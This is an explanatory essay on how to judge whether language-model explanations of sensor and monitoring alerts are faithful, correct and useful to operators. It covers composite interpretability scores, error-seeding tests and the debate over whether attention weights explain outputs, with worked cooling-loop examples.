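# Measuring whether AI explanations of sensor and monitoring alerts are true and help operators

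## What does an explanation of an alert have to get right?

Monitoring systems track readings, such as the pressures in an oil well or the temperatures in a cooling plant, and raise an alert when the measurements become abnormal. Traditionally, an alert has been little more than a tag name, a value or a flashing light. Engineers are now adding language models to tell the person on duty why an alert went off and what to do about it. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text that can write fluent prose. *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives the usual reason for adding them: conventional diagnosis programs output an anomaly score or a fault category, and neither answers "Why" or "How to repair".

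A language model will produce an explanation for any alert, including a false one. Judging the explanation is harder than producing it. An explanation can describe the readings accurately but misidentify the fault, or identify the fault correctly but help no one, and each of these failures needs its own test.

### From the sensor to the operator

Sensors record the physical state of a plant as timestamped numbers. The *detector* is the program that scores this data and raises an alert. It typically reduces many readings to one score and compares that score with a threshold, so the alert contains far less information than the original data, often just a time, a score, and sometimes a label for the suspected fault. The *explainer* is the language model that turns the alert, and whatever else its designers chose to supply, such as recent readings or a list of known faults, into a few sentences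 of explanation. The operator reads these alongside the ordinary displays and decides whether to act.

The whole chain exists to produce that action. The alarm standard of ISA, the International Society of Automation, states that the primary function of alarm systems is to notify operators of abnormal conditions and support their response. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's safety regulator, goes further and says that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse.

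*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes how sensor readings were turned into a written explanation in an experiment on a working loop that purifies liquid sodium at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The facility's operators made one thermocouple read 10 °C too high. A diagnostic program called PRO-AID compares the loop's readings with physical equations such as a heat balance. About a minute after the tampering, five of its checks failed, and that combination matched only one fault, a bad reading from that thermocouple. A software layer passed the diagnosis, the failed checks and the sensors behind them to the language model GPT-4, which put them into words. The experimenters could tell that the answer was right because they had planted the fault themselves, but control rooms rarely have a known fault to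 check an explanation against.

### Who decides and who writes

In the sodium experiment, GPT-4 explained a diagnosis that another program had already made. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, built a stricter version. Conventional detectors decide whether an odd reading reflects a change in the process, a failing instrument or a value corrupted on its way to the screen. The language model may only put that decision into words, and mechanical rules reject any text that names a different cause or quotes a number absent from the evidence. When the detectors are wrong, the explanations are wrong too. The detectors named the wrong cause in 26 of 260 test incidents, and every explanation of those incidents that passed the rules repeated the mistake. Klymenko defends the design on the grounds that language models were worse at naming the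 cause. Four fairly small models, given the same evidence, were right in 47 to 59 percent of incidents, against 90 percent for the detectors.

Some designs let a language model confirm or reject a proposed fault label. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells*, Lopes, Vieira and colleagues (2026) placed a language model after the detector and gave it the proposed label and summary statistics for four sensors, but not the raw readings. The model rejected 28 of 38 wrong labels, but it also failed to confirm 49 of 149 correct ones.

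In some systems, the same model both detects a problem and explains it. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, gave language models hourly data from a simulated heating and cooling system and asked whether the latest hour was abnormal, and why. *SCOPE* (2026) describes the same arrangement for air traffic control, where a model checks whether pilots have correctly repeated the controller's instructions.

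An outsider can check a narrator's text against the detector's own computation, but there is no such separate record when one model both detects and explains. The design in *SCOPE* assumes that using the same model ensures consistent reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this, because a language model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. Whether the explanation is consistent with the answer therefore needs to be tested.

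### A cooling loop at 14:05

An invented example that can be worked out by hand illustrates the distinctions. A pump draws water through a strainer, a mesh on the suction side that catches debris, and pushes the water around a cooling loop. Fans carry the heat away. Three sensors report the following at 14:05, with deviations in standard deviations (the typical distance of a normal reading from the sensor's average).

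| Sensor | Normal value | Standard deviation | Reading at 14:05 | Deviation | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 100 L/min | 2 | 88 | −6 | 36 |
| Motor current | 20 A | 0.5 | 19 | −2 | 4 |
| Outlet temperature | 40 °C | 1 | 41 | +1 | 1 |

The detector adds the squares and raises an alert when the sum exceeds 16. With $x_i$ for a reading, $\mu_i$ for its normal value and $\sigma_i$ for its standard deviation, the score is

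$$S = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 = 36 + 4 + 1 = 41,$$

so the alert goes off.

The true cause is a partly blocked suction strainer. Hydraulic Institute's *Why Pump Power is Higher than Expected* (2021) lists greater flow and head (the pressure the pump has to supply) among the reasons for high power draw. Here the pump is moving less water, which can reduce the current it draws, so the two readings fall together. The fault is ordinary. Digital Refining, a trade publication, describes a case in which engineers took apart a troublesome pump and found debris in a strainer that someone had installed backwards.

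Suppose two explainers each write a message about this alert.

Explanation A: "Coolant flow has fallen to 88 L/min and pump motor current to 19 A. This points to a restriction on the suction side. Inspect the strainer."

Explanation B: "Outlet temperature has reached 48 °C because a cooling fan is failing."

Both are fluent, specific and short. An operator who saw only the text would have little reason to prefer one to the other.

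### Four qualities, and one that imitates them

| Quality | The question | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the signal | Are the statements about sensor, value, direction and time true of the data? | Yes | No: the reading was 41 °C |
| Faithfulness to the detector | Are these the reasons that made the detector raise the alert? | Yes, chiefly the flow | No: temperature added 1 to a score of 41 |
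| Diagnostic correctness | Is the named cause the real one? | Yes | No |
| Operator usefulness | How does the explanation change the operator's decisions, speed or workload? | Probably for the better | Probably for the worse |
| Plausibility | How convincing does it seem, true or not? | High | High |

Faithfulness to the signal is the easiest requirement to check, because it takes only the readings. A fluent explanation can still contradict the readings it quotes. Lee and colleagues print an explanation of a false alarm written by one of their models, a small one now well behind the current generation. It describes an airflow of 1000 as "well above" the previous maximum, which it then gives as 1000.

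Judging whether an explanation is faithful to the detector requires knowing what the detector did with the readings. Returning the flow to 100 L/min lowers the score to 5, well short of an alert, while returning the current to 20 A only lowers it to 37. The alert therefore depended on the flow, and the current only added to the score, but A doesn't mention this difference. The detector also squares every deviation, so a flow of 112 L/min would have given the same score as 88. The word *fall* in A therefore describes the data, not anything the detector took into account. B gives a cause that could have produced an alert but did not produce this one. A temperature of 48 °C would be eight standard deviations above normal and would add 64 to the score. An operator who could see the total of 41 might catch the error, because one sensor cannot contribute more than the total.

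Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that an explanation can have one kind of faithfulness without the other, even when it contains no false statement. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index. They then used two standard methods to compute attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to the output. One method gave body mass index no credit because the model never used it. The other gave it some credit because it varies together with inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues defend the first method for describing the model and the second for describing the world. If the cooling-loop detector had never received the motor current, A's remark about current would still be true and a good clue to the blockage, but it would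 no longer be a reason for the alert.

Whether a diagnosis is correct depends on something outside the data. A sum of squares doesn't refer to strainers or fans, so the explainer has to get the cause from general knowledge, a fault list or a manual, and someone eventually has to open the pump to check. A method that detects faults well may still diagnose them poorly. For *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues collected 215 recordings from a cloud storage system, many of them with deliberate failures of disks, servers or software. Three strong detectors did barely better than chance at identifying which of the 171 recorded measurements were affected. Five language models, working without a detector's help, scored between 14 and 21 percent on average at naming the type of failure, depending on how the data was presented. Telling them which components were affected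 raised that score by only about five points.

An explanation's usefulness is how much better an operator does with it than without it, which can be measured only in trials with operators, not by reading the text. The table therefore has "probably" in both cells. A is true throughout, but a veteran who sees flow and current drop together may already be walking to the strainer, in which case A changes nothing. B would send an operator who trusts it to the fans while the pump stays starved, but it might do no harm to one who checks the temperature display first.

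Plausibility needs its own category because A and B are both plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that people's judgements of an explanation's quality measure only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its reasons would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject scoring faithfulness against human-written answers. If a detector raises a false alarm for bad reasons, a faithful explanation would report those reasons. Readers' approval is a weak signal in any case. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found that participants rated explanations with no new information as highly as informative ones that led to better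 performance.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of these qualities into three levels, based on how much they involve people.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a computed formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without involving users. Klymenko's rule about numbers is a test of this kind, and it would reject B because 48 doesn't appear in the evidence. A composite interpretability index, which combines quantities such as attention weights, information gain and rated clarity into one score, also relies largely on proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them, but this step is easy to skip because the measures can be computed without it.

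*Human-grounded* evaluation has people do simplified tasks. Volunteers might read an explanation of the 14:05 alert and then predict whether the detector would still have gone off with flow at its normal 100 L/min. Explanation A steers them towards the correct answer, which is no, and explanation B steers them away from it, so the task distinguishes two explanations that a clarity rating might not. Laypeople can take part, which lowers costs and allows more participants.

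*Application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on the real task or a shortened version of it. For alerts, this means measuring whether plant operators find the fault and how long they take. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a comparison with how much operators gain from explanations written by a human expert. This level of evaluation is expensive, but it comes closest to what HSE asks of an alarm.

An explanation that passes the highest level still has to be checked against the others. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind a model's answer, but instead highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Similarly, a control-room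 explainer might write clear sentences for real faults and muddled ones for false alarms. It could do well in a trial with operators even if every reason it gave was invented.

Herrewijnen and colleagues take the opposite view of such a system, holding that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong as a claim about averages, given the highlighting example, but it is more persuasive about unusual cases. Operators who rely on crisp sentences depend on a correlation between style and accuracy, which a new kind of fault may break without changing the prose.

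## What does a composite interpretability index measure?

Trials with operators are slow and need real or staged faults, so developers often report a computed score instead. *Adaptive and Explainable AI Agents for Anomaly Detection in Critical IoT Infrastructure* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) compares a language-model agent with a rule-based detector for monitoring networked sensors. The agent scores 87.3 percent on what they call an interpretability index, and the detector scores 41.5 percent. Sharma and Mehta take this as confirmation that the agent can explain its actions in a way people understand.

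The paper doesn't give enough detail to work out what makes up the 45.8-point difference between the two programs. The details it does give suggest that a true explanation and a false one could get about the same score.

### What the paper reports

Sharma and Mehta describe a simulated smart building whose sensors, for things like temperature, carbon dioxide, vibration and power use, sent readings every five seconds. They collected about 180,000 records over two weeks, injected lost data packets, spikes, shifts in behaviour and simulated cyberattacks, and checked the anomaly labels by hand. Somewhat confusingly, the results are for a simulated smart grid and a simulated healthcare system. In those results, the agent detected anomalies with 95.4 percent accuracy, compared with 82.1 percent for the baseline, and had a false positive rate of 4.2 percent, compared with 14.7 percent.

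The index has three components, labelled in a chart of the results as information gain, attention weight transparency and decision rationale clarity. Information gain is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, here presumably about whether the data is anomalous. Attention weights are numbers a model uses to set how much each input counts when it combines them. Decision rationale clarity is presumably someone's rating of the written explanation.

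Those are guesses because none of the paper's ten numbered equations defines the index or information gain. Sharma and Mehta give no weights for combining the components. They also don't say who rated the rationales, how many explanations the raters read or what question they answered. One equation defines each sensor's attribution as the rate at which the anomaly score changes with that sensor's reading, but the paper doesn't connect this attribution to the index.

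More seriously, Sharma and Mehta do not report checking the explanations against known faults. The one explanation they describe attributes a voltage drop at a node called R3 to a malfunctioning heating and ventilation unit, and they commend it for going beyond a bare error message. They had injected the anomalies themselves, so they could have checked whether that unit was faulty when the voltage dropped. If the drop came from a spoofed sensor, the explanation was wrong despite its detail.

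### A rule that explains itself

The low score for the rule-based detector is odd, because an explanation of its alerts can be completely faithful to the detector. Suppose a rule raises an alert whenever coolant flow is below 94 L/min. The message "Flow is 88 L/min; the limit is 94" is then a complete and exact account of why the alert went off, and anyone can confirm it by raising the reading above 94 and watching the alert clear.

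The rule also has no attention weights, because it only compares one number with another. Yet Sharma and Mehta write that the agent did significantly better on all three components, which implies that the rule received some value for attention. How they set that value could greatly affect the result. If the three components counted equally and the rule got zero for attention, its total could not exceed 66.7 percent, however good its messages were. Attention alone could then account for up to 33.3 of the 45.8 points.

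The ranking still has some merit, because an operator told only that flow is below its limit doesn't learn why it fell, and may well prefer a message that suggests a cause. The index may be rewarding explanations for how much information they offer. But a suggested cause helps only if it is right, and the index as described has no component that measures this.

### The attention formula as printed

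Sharma and Mehta define the attention weights in their equation 5. In slightly simpler notation, with the time index left out, the weight of sensor $i$ among $N$ sensors is

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+\cdots+e^{s_N}},\qquad s_i=\mathbf{v}\cdot\tanh(W\mathbf{h}+U\mathbf{c}).$$

The first formula is standard. It turns raw scores $s_i$ into positive weights that add up to 1. The second ought to give each sensor a raw score of its own, but $\mathbf{h}$ summarises all the sensors together at the current moment, $\mathbf{c}$ averages the summaries from the preceding steps, and $\mathbf{v}$, $W$ and $U$ are parameters that all sensors share. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $i$. Every sensor therefore has the same raw score $s$, and

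$$a_i=\frac{e^{s}}{N e^{s}}=\frac{1}{N}.$$

In a plant with three sensors, each would get a weight of one third regardless of its readings. The paper's next equation, which uses these weights to combine the sensors, would then reduce to a plain average.

This may be a misprint. The next equation contains a separate vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ for each sensor, and replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h}_i$ would fix the formula. The software may well have used the corrected version, but Sharma and Mehta don't report the weight of any individual sensor, so a reader can't tell. It is also unclear what "transparency" would mean for these weights, since weights of 1/N are as easy to read as any others but carry no information about the alert.

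The paper is also ambiguous about how the detector works. Its equations define the anomaly score as a distance from normal behaviour, while its algorithm computes it from the gap between the actual and predicted readings. An explanation could be faithful to one version of the detector but not the other.

### Information gain

Information gain has a standard definition, which Sharma and Mehta may or may not have used. Let $Y$ stand for whether a window of data is anomalous, and $X$ for whether some condition holds in that window. The entropy $H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when yes and no are equally likely. The information gain is

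$$IG = H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average entropy that remains once $X$ is known.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recorded windows are anomalous. The condition "flow low" flags 120 windows, of which 90 are anomalous.

| Windows | Number | Anomalous | Share anomalous | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.4690 |
| Flagged "flow low" | 120 | 90 | 75% | 0.8113 |
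| Not flagged | 880 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.0897 |

The remaining entropy is $0.12\times0.8113+0.88\times0.0897\approx0.176$ bits, so the gain is $0.469-0.176\approx0.293$ bits. Knowing whether the flow is low removes more than 60 percent of the uncertainty, so low flow is a good condition for a detector to use.

The 0.293 bits describes the condition across all 1,000 windows, but an explanation concerns just one. The 30 false alarms among the flagged windows share the same value as the 90 real anomalies. Entropy is also higher in the flagged windows, which are the ones that need explaining, than it was before anyone looked at the flow. The probability of an anomaly was 10 percent then, and it is 75 percent when the flow is low, which is closer to even odds. The average entropy falls only because the other 880 windows become so predictable.

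Information gain also ignores direction, because entropy depends on how a condition divides the windows, whatever the two groups are called. Relabeling the same 120 windows "flow high" leaves the gain at 0.293 bits. An explanation that tells the operator flow has risen when it has fallen therefore gets the same gain as a correct one.

### Two explanations of one alert

A more general limitation is that neither of the computed components depends on the text of the explanation. Developers calculate information gain from the data and its labels, and they read attention weights off the model as it processes the readings. Both numbers are therefore fixed once the alert has gone off, whatever the explainer writes.

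Consider the two messages about the cooling loop from earlier: A, which correctly pointed to a blocked strainer, and B, which gave a false temperature and blamed a fan. Suppose the index is a weighted sum of information gain $G$, an attention score $T$ and rated clarity $C$:

$$I=w_G\,G+w_T\,T+w_C\,C(\text{text}).$$

Because $G$ and $T$ are the same for both messages, they cancel in the comparison:

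$$I_A-I_B=w_C\,(C_A-C_B).$$

Only rated clarity can differ between the true explanation, A, and the false one, B. If raters give A 80 points for clarity and B 86, perhaps because B is shorter, and the three components count equally, B scores two points higher on the index. Raters who see only the text cannot know that the temperature was normal. If they had seen the data and marked B down heavily, its index score would have fallen by only a third as much.

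The computed components of such an index could take the explanation's text into account. A developer could calculate the gain for the condition that the explanation cites, or look up the attention on the sensor it names. A would then get the value for flow, and B the value for temperature. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) describes a similar score. Its model uses attention weights to represent the influence of one sensor on another. A diagnosis is a set of these influences, and its score is the average change in their weights, so different diagnoses get different scores.

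That is an improvement if attention shows what the model relied on, which experiments have called into question. The score would still miss many errors. As long as A named the flow sensor, its attention score would be the same even if it wrongly described flow as having risen, gave a wrong value or identified a different part as the cause.

Scoring an explanation's text doesn't guarantee that the score reflects its accuracy either. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) describes a chatbot that explains anomalies in system logs and shows attention weights next to its answers. In the paper's evaluation, the chatbot's messages scored at roughly a tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level on readability formulas. Such formulas use measures like words per sentence and syllables per word. "Fallen" and "risen" have two syllables each, so an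 explanation that wrongly swaps one for the other gets the same grade.

An index like this is still useful, mostly for maintaining the system. Conditions with high information gain are good candidates for inputs to the explainer, and a gain that shrinks from month to month is a warning that the sensor readings no longer separate faults from normal operation. If someone programmed equation 5 as printed, the resulting bug would show up as attention weights of exactly 1/N on every sensor. Clarity ratings can identify messages that nobody understands. Three separate numbers work better for these purposes than a total, because a rise in one component of a total can hide a fall in another.

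### Seeding errors into correct explanations

Developers can test fairly cheaply whether an index responds to the truth of an explanation. They take explanations that they know to be correct, preferably of faults they planted, and make several copies of each with a single error in every copy. Then they score all the versions and see whether the score falls. Applied to the blocked strainer, the test might use these versions:

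| Version | Text | Should the score fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Coolant flow is six standard deviations below normal, which suggests a blocked strainer. | – |
| Reworded | The strainer is probably blocked, since coolant flow is six standard deviations below normal. | No |
| Wrong sensor | Motor current is six standard deviations below normal, which suggests a blocked strainer. | Yes |
| Wrong direction | Coolant flow is six standard deviations above normal, which suggests a blocked strainer. | Yes |
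| Wrong cause | Coolant flow is six standard deviations below normal, which suggests a failing fan. | Yes |

If Sharma and Mehta's information gain and attention components are what their names suggest, they would be identical in all five rows, so any drop would have to come from the people rating clarity.

The idea has been around for some years. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) calls it a sanity check that a good faithfulness metric should give lower scores to explanations constructed to be unfaithful. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned it into a number called diagnosticity. For a metric $F$ and a pair of explanations of which $u$ is really more faithful than $v$,

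$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v),$$

the probability that the metric also ranks $u$ above $v$. The same formula works for errors of sensor, direction or cause if "more faithful" becomes "more accurate".

Diagnosticity and paired AUROC, another common measure, treat ties differently. An index that always gives both versions the same score has a diagnosticity of 0, because it never ranks the better one higher. Paired AUROC counts each tie as half a success, so that index would score 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

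*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) is a good model for designing such a test, although it studies whether language models can grade mathematical reasoning. The experimenters took 720 correct solutions and made five versions of each, an unedited control and four copies with one type of error each, for a total of 3,600 texts. For one error type, they changed a number around the middle of the solution and left the final answer correct, so that a grader couldn't succeed by looking only at the first or last step. They then compared versions of the same solution, so that differences in difficulty between problems wouldn't affect the comparison. Pairing also lets the test be small. If an index gives the two versions different scores in 20 pairs of explanations but has no sensitivity to errors, it would favour the correct version in 15 or more of those pairs only about 2 percent of the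 time.

The reworded copy shows whether a score falls because the wording changed rather than because the report contains errors. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight metrics for written reports on CT scans. It inserted one, two or many errors into correct reports, and separately had a language model rephrase reports without changing their medical content. BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning between two texts, fell by only about 0.02 even with many errors. GREEN, which uses a trained model to count errors, fell by 0.08, 0.13 and 0.61 with one, two and many errors. F1-RadGraph, which compares the medical entities and relations in two reports, also fell steadily, by up to 0.40. But harmless rephrasing changed its score by between −42 and +69 percent, a flaw that inserting errors alone would not have revealed. The inserted errors were mostly swaps of left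 and right and added or removed negations, the nearest medical equivalents of a wrong direction. A small language model inserted them, and nobody independently checked its edits.

Even elaborate scores can fail this kind of test. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the rubrics, or lists of marking criteria, that three medical benchmarks use to grade answers from language models. They inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed danger sign, and graded both versions with the same rubric. On every benchmark, the most common result was a tie. The best paired AUROC was 0.599, and some rubrics gave the version with the error a higher score. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged in 80 percent of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Farrow and colleagues had not verified that the original answers were free of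 errors. A test of alert explanations can avoid this weakness by starting from planted faults.

A further experiment in the same study helps explain the ties. With highly specific rubrics, the paired AUROC on the hardest errors was 0.792. When Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked particular facts, it dropped to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6 to 39 percent. A score falls reliably only if one of its criteria checks the fact that the error changed. Broad criteria such as relevance and completeness did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a general rating of clarity would probably do little as well.

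Purpose-built measures of faithfulness have also been unreliable. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited what language models believed so that two versions of a model gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions would deny that Paris is the capital of France, one because it believed the capital was Berlin and the other because it believed it was London. Each explanation is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. None of the seven metrics was significantly better than the random baseline of 0.50 on all four tasks with both models, and the most reliable one was significantly better in five of the eight measurements. Another scored 0.824 on a fact-checking task with one model and 0.280 with the other. The test may partly explain these results, since the edits didn't always work and the models in the main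 experiments were small. Still, a metric can work with one model and fail with another, so it needs to be tested on the system it will be used to evaluate.

### Other composite scores

*Explainable Predictive Maintenance is Not Enough* (Kundu and Hoque, 2023) proposes another composite score, a "trust score" for explanations of a model's predictions of how long a jet engine will last. It was meant to help choose between three attribution methods that often disagreed about which sensors mattered most. The score combines four measures. The first, fidelity, is the overlap between the sensors an explanation ranks highest and those that matter most to the model. The other three are higher when explanations stay the same across identical cases, slightly altered readings and different models. A method whose explanation was always the outlet temperature would score perfectly on all three.

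Kundu and Hoque report no test with seeded errors. They used the score to compare explanation methods on batches of ten predictions. SHAP usually scored highest, but LIME scored higher on another ten samples from the same dataset. They conclude that engineers should choose the method for each batch, but the ranking may have changed because ten samples are too few to make it stable.

Combining more measures doesn't necessarily help. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tried all 127 combinations of seven metrics to predict how people rated explanations of what would have to change for a model to give a different output. Linear models did worse than guessing the average rating. The best result from any type of model used three metrics and accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings, and predictions got worse with five or more.

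The choice of weights may matter less than the choice of components. *AnomalyJev* (2026) scores explanations of defects in images, giving an explanation with the right verdict 1, 0.5 or 0.25 points for zero, one or two wrong details. On one dataset, the resulting ranking correlated with that of experts at 0.94. Other point values in the same order made no difference, but giving zero to every explanation with a wrong detail cut the correlation to 0.77. If that holds for alerts, Sharma and Mehta's missing weights are a smaller problem than the lack of any component that depends on whether the explanation is true.

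At least one composite has been tested by error seeding, though in medicine. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) scores chains of medical reasoning with a weighted combination of rewards and penalties. The study introduced seven kinds of fault into correct chains, such as an altered number or a missing key point, then rescored each chain to see how much each fault lowered the score.

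Some monitoring scores avoid the central weakness by including the known fault in the calculation. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of two measures: how early a truly faulty sensor appears among the top-ranked sensors, and how much of the anomaly it stays there. The harmonic mean is low if either measure is low. A method that finds the sensor after one minute of a ten-minute anomaly but keeps it on the list for only one minute gets 0.9 for earliness and 0.1 for persistence. A plain average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. A method that never names a faulty sensor gets zero. The score cannot detect a wrong direction or cause, because it is calculated only from the list of sensors.

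Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) go further in *SREGym*, which covers failures in cloud software. They inject a fault, ask an AI agent to diagnose it in words, and have a language model compare the diagnosis with a description of the true cause. The language model answers nine yes-or-no questions about whether the diagnosis correctly identifies the component, the details of the fault and the extent of the damage. The three topics count equally, and a diagnosis needs seven ninths of the total to pass. A diagnosis that gets every question about the component wrong can score at most two thirds, so it fails however clear or detailed the rest is.

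Clark and colleagues publish the formula and the weights. On 100 diagnoses, the grader's verdicts matched a human expert's 95 percent of the time. The same calculation would have caught explanation B, because it takes both the explanation's text and the true cause as inputs. But nobody yet knows the true cause of a live alert, so a score like this can show how often an explainer was right about planted faults, but an operator can't use it to decide whether to believe the message on the screen.

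## Do attention weights show which readings the model used?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the reading with the largest attention weight can be taken as the reason for an alert. Attention weights are appealing as explanations because they seem to give operators that reason directly. Sharma and Mehta's index gives credit for this kind of transparency, and at least one monitoring chatbot bases its explanations on attention weights.

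### From weights to output

Attention is the step in which a model combines information from different parts of its input. The model first splits the input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. From each vector it computes a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it multiplies that position's query by the key of every position $j$ it can see, which gives a score for each. It then turns the scores into weights and uses them to add up the values:

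$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_n e^{q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights depend only on queries and keys, but the output also depends on the values.

Suppose a model is processing the cooling-loop readings from 14:05, and that each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

| Reading | Score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
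|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet temperature | 2 | 0.665 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Flow | 1 | 0.245 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Motor current | 0 | 0.090 | −2 | −0.18 |
| Total | | 1 | | 1.00 |

Flow supplies nearly all of the output with less than a quarter of the attention, while motor current contributes negatively. Temperature supplies only a fifth of the output but gets two thirds of the attention, so anyone who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that it mattered most.

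Real value vectors contain many numbers, so they differ in direction as well as size. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, express a token's share of the output as

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,v_j),$$

the attention weight times the relative length of the value vector times its alignment with the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the attention weight alone accounted for 5.5 percent of the variation in these shares. The figure rose to 44.9 percent without the first token of each text, and to 83.4 percent when the calculation also included alignment. Cunningham and Muça Cirone then blanked out tokens in four models of seven or eight billion parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Of the four rankings they tried, raw attention was the worst at picking out the tokens that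 mattered.

A model also repeats the attention step many times. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each (a head is a separate copy of the calculation), so it produces 144 sets of weights for a single text. After the first layer, the vector at flow's position already contains information from other positions, so a large weight on that position in the tenth layer may reflect temperature information added in earlier layers.

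Weights over whole layers can mislead in the same way. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines a model that uses attention to choose among the outputs of its earlier layers. One of these outputs had less than half the weight of another, yet removing it did about five times as much damage.

### Tokens that attract attention regardless of content

The first token stood out in the Llama figures because it is usually an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines sinks as tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the meaning or the task. The usual example is the marker that opens every text. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

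Sinks can take a large share of the attention without dominating the output because their value vectors are usually short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that these vectors were 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text. In most of the model families with sinks, the sinks took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the output, measured by vector length. In some layers of Gemma-4, however, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and removing the sinks changed the output's direction considerably.

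Deleting sinks from a heat map and trusting whatever remains would therefore be a mistake. Even sinks with short value vectors can affect the output. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, Llama's predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels out many small, irrelevant contributions from other tokens. An operator can't learn anything about the plant from this effect, even though it changes the output.

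### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the idea on models that classified texts or answered questions about them. Most of their results concern a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions, carrying information from each word to the next. An attention layer then weights the resulting vectors.

They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is how quickly the output changes with the input, and leave-one-out is how much the output changes when the word is removed. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Across the datasets and classes, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. A τ of 0.4 means two rankings without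 ties put 70 percent of pairs in the same order.

Attention weights agreed much better with gradients, at 0.48 to 0.84, when the network processed each word separately before applying attention. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from mixing information from several words into each vector. A weight is easier to interpret when its vector represents only one word, or one sensor reading.

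Jain and Wallace then changed the weights but kept the rest of the model fixed. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and the prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than a small margin (0.01 for text classification). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. However, when a patient's notes contained clear signs of diabetes, moving attention away from those signs did change the prediction.

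Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead made up new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any working model would produce them. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. If a detector relies on the left of two thermometers in the same pipe, it could give the same output by relying on the right one, but it would still be true that it relied on the left one.

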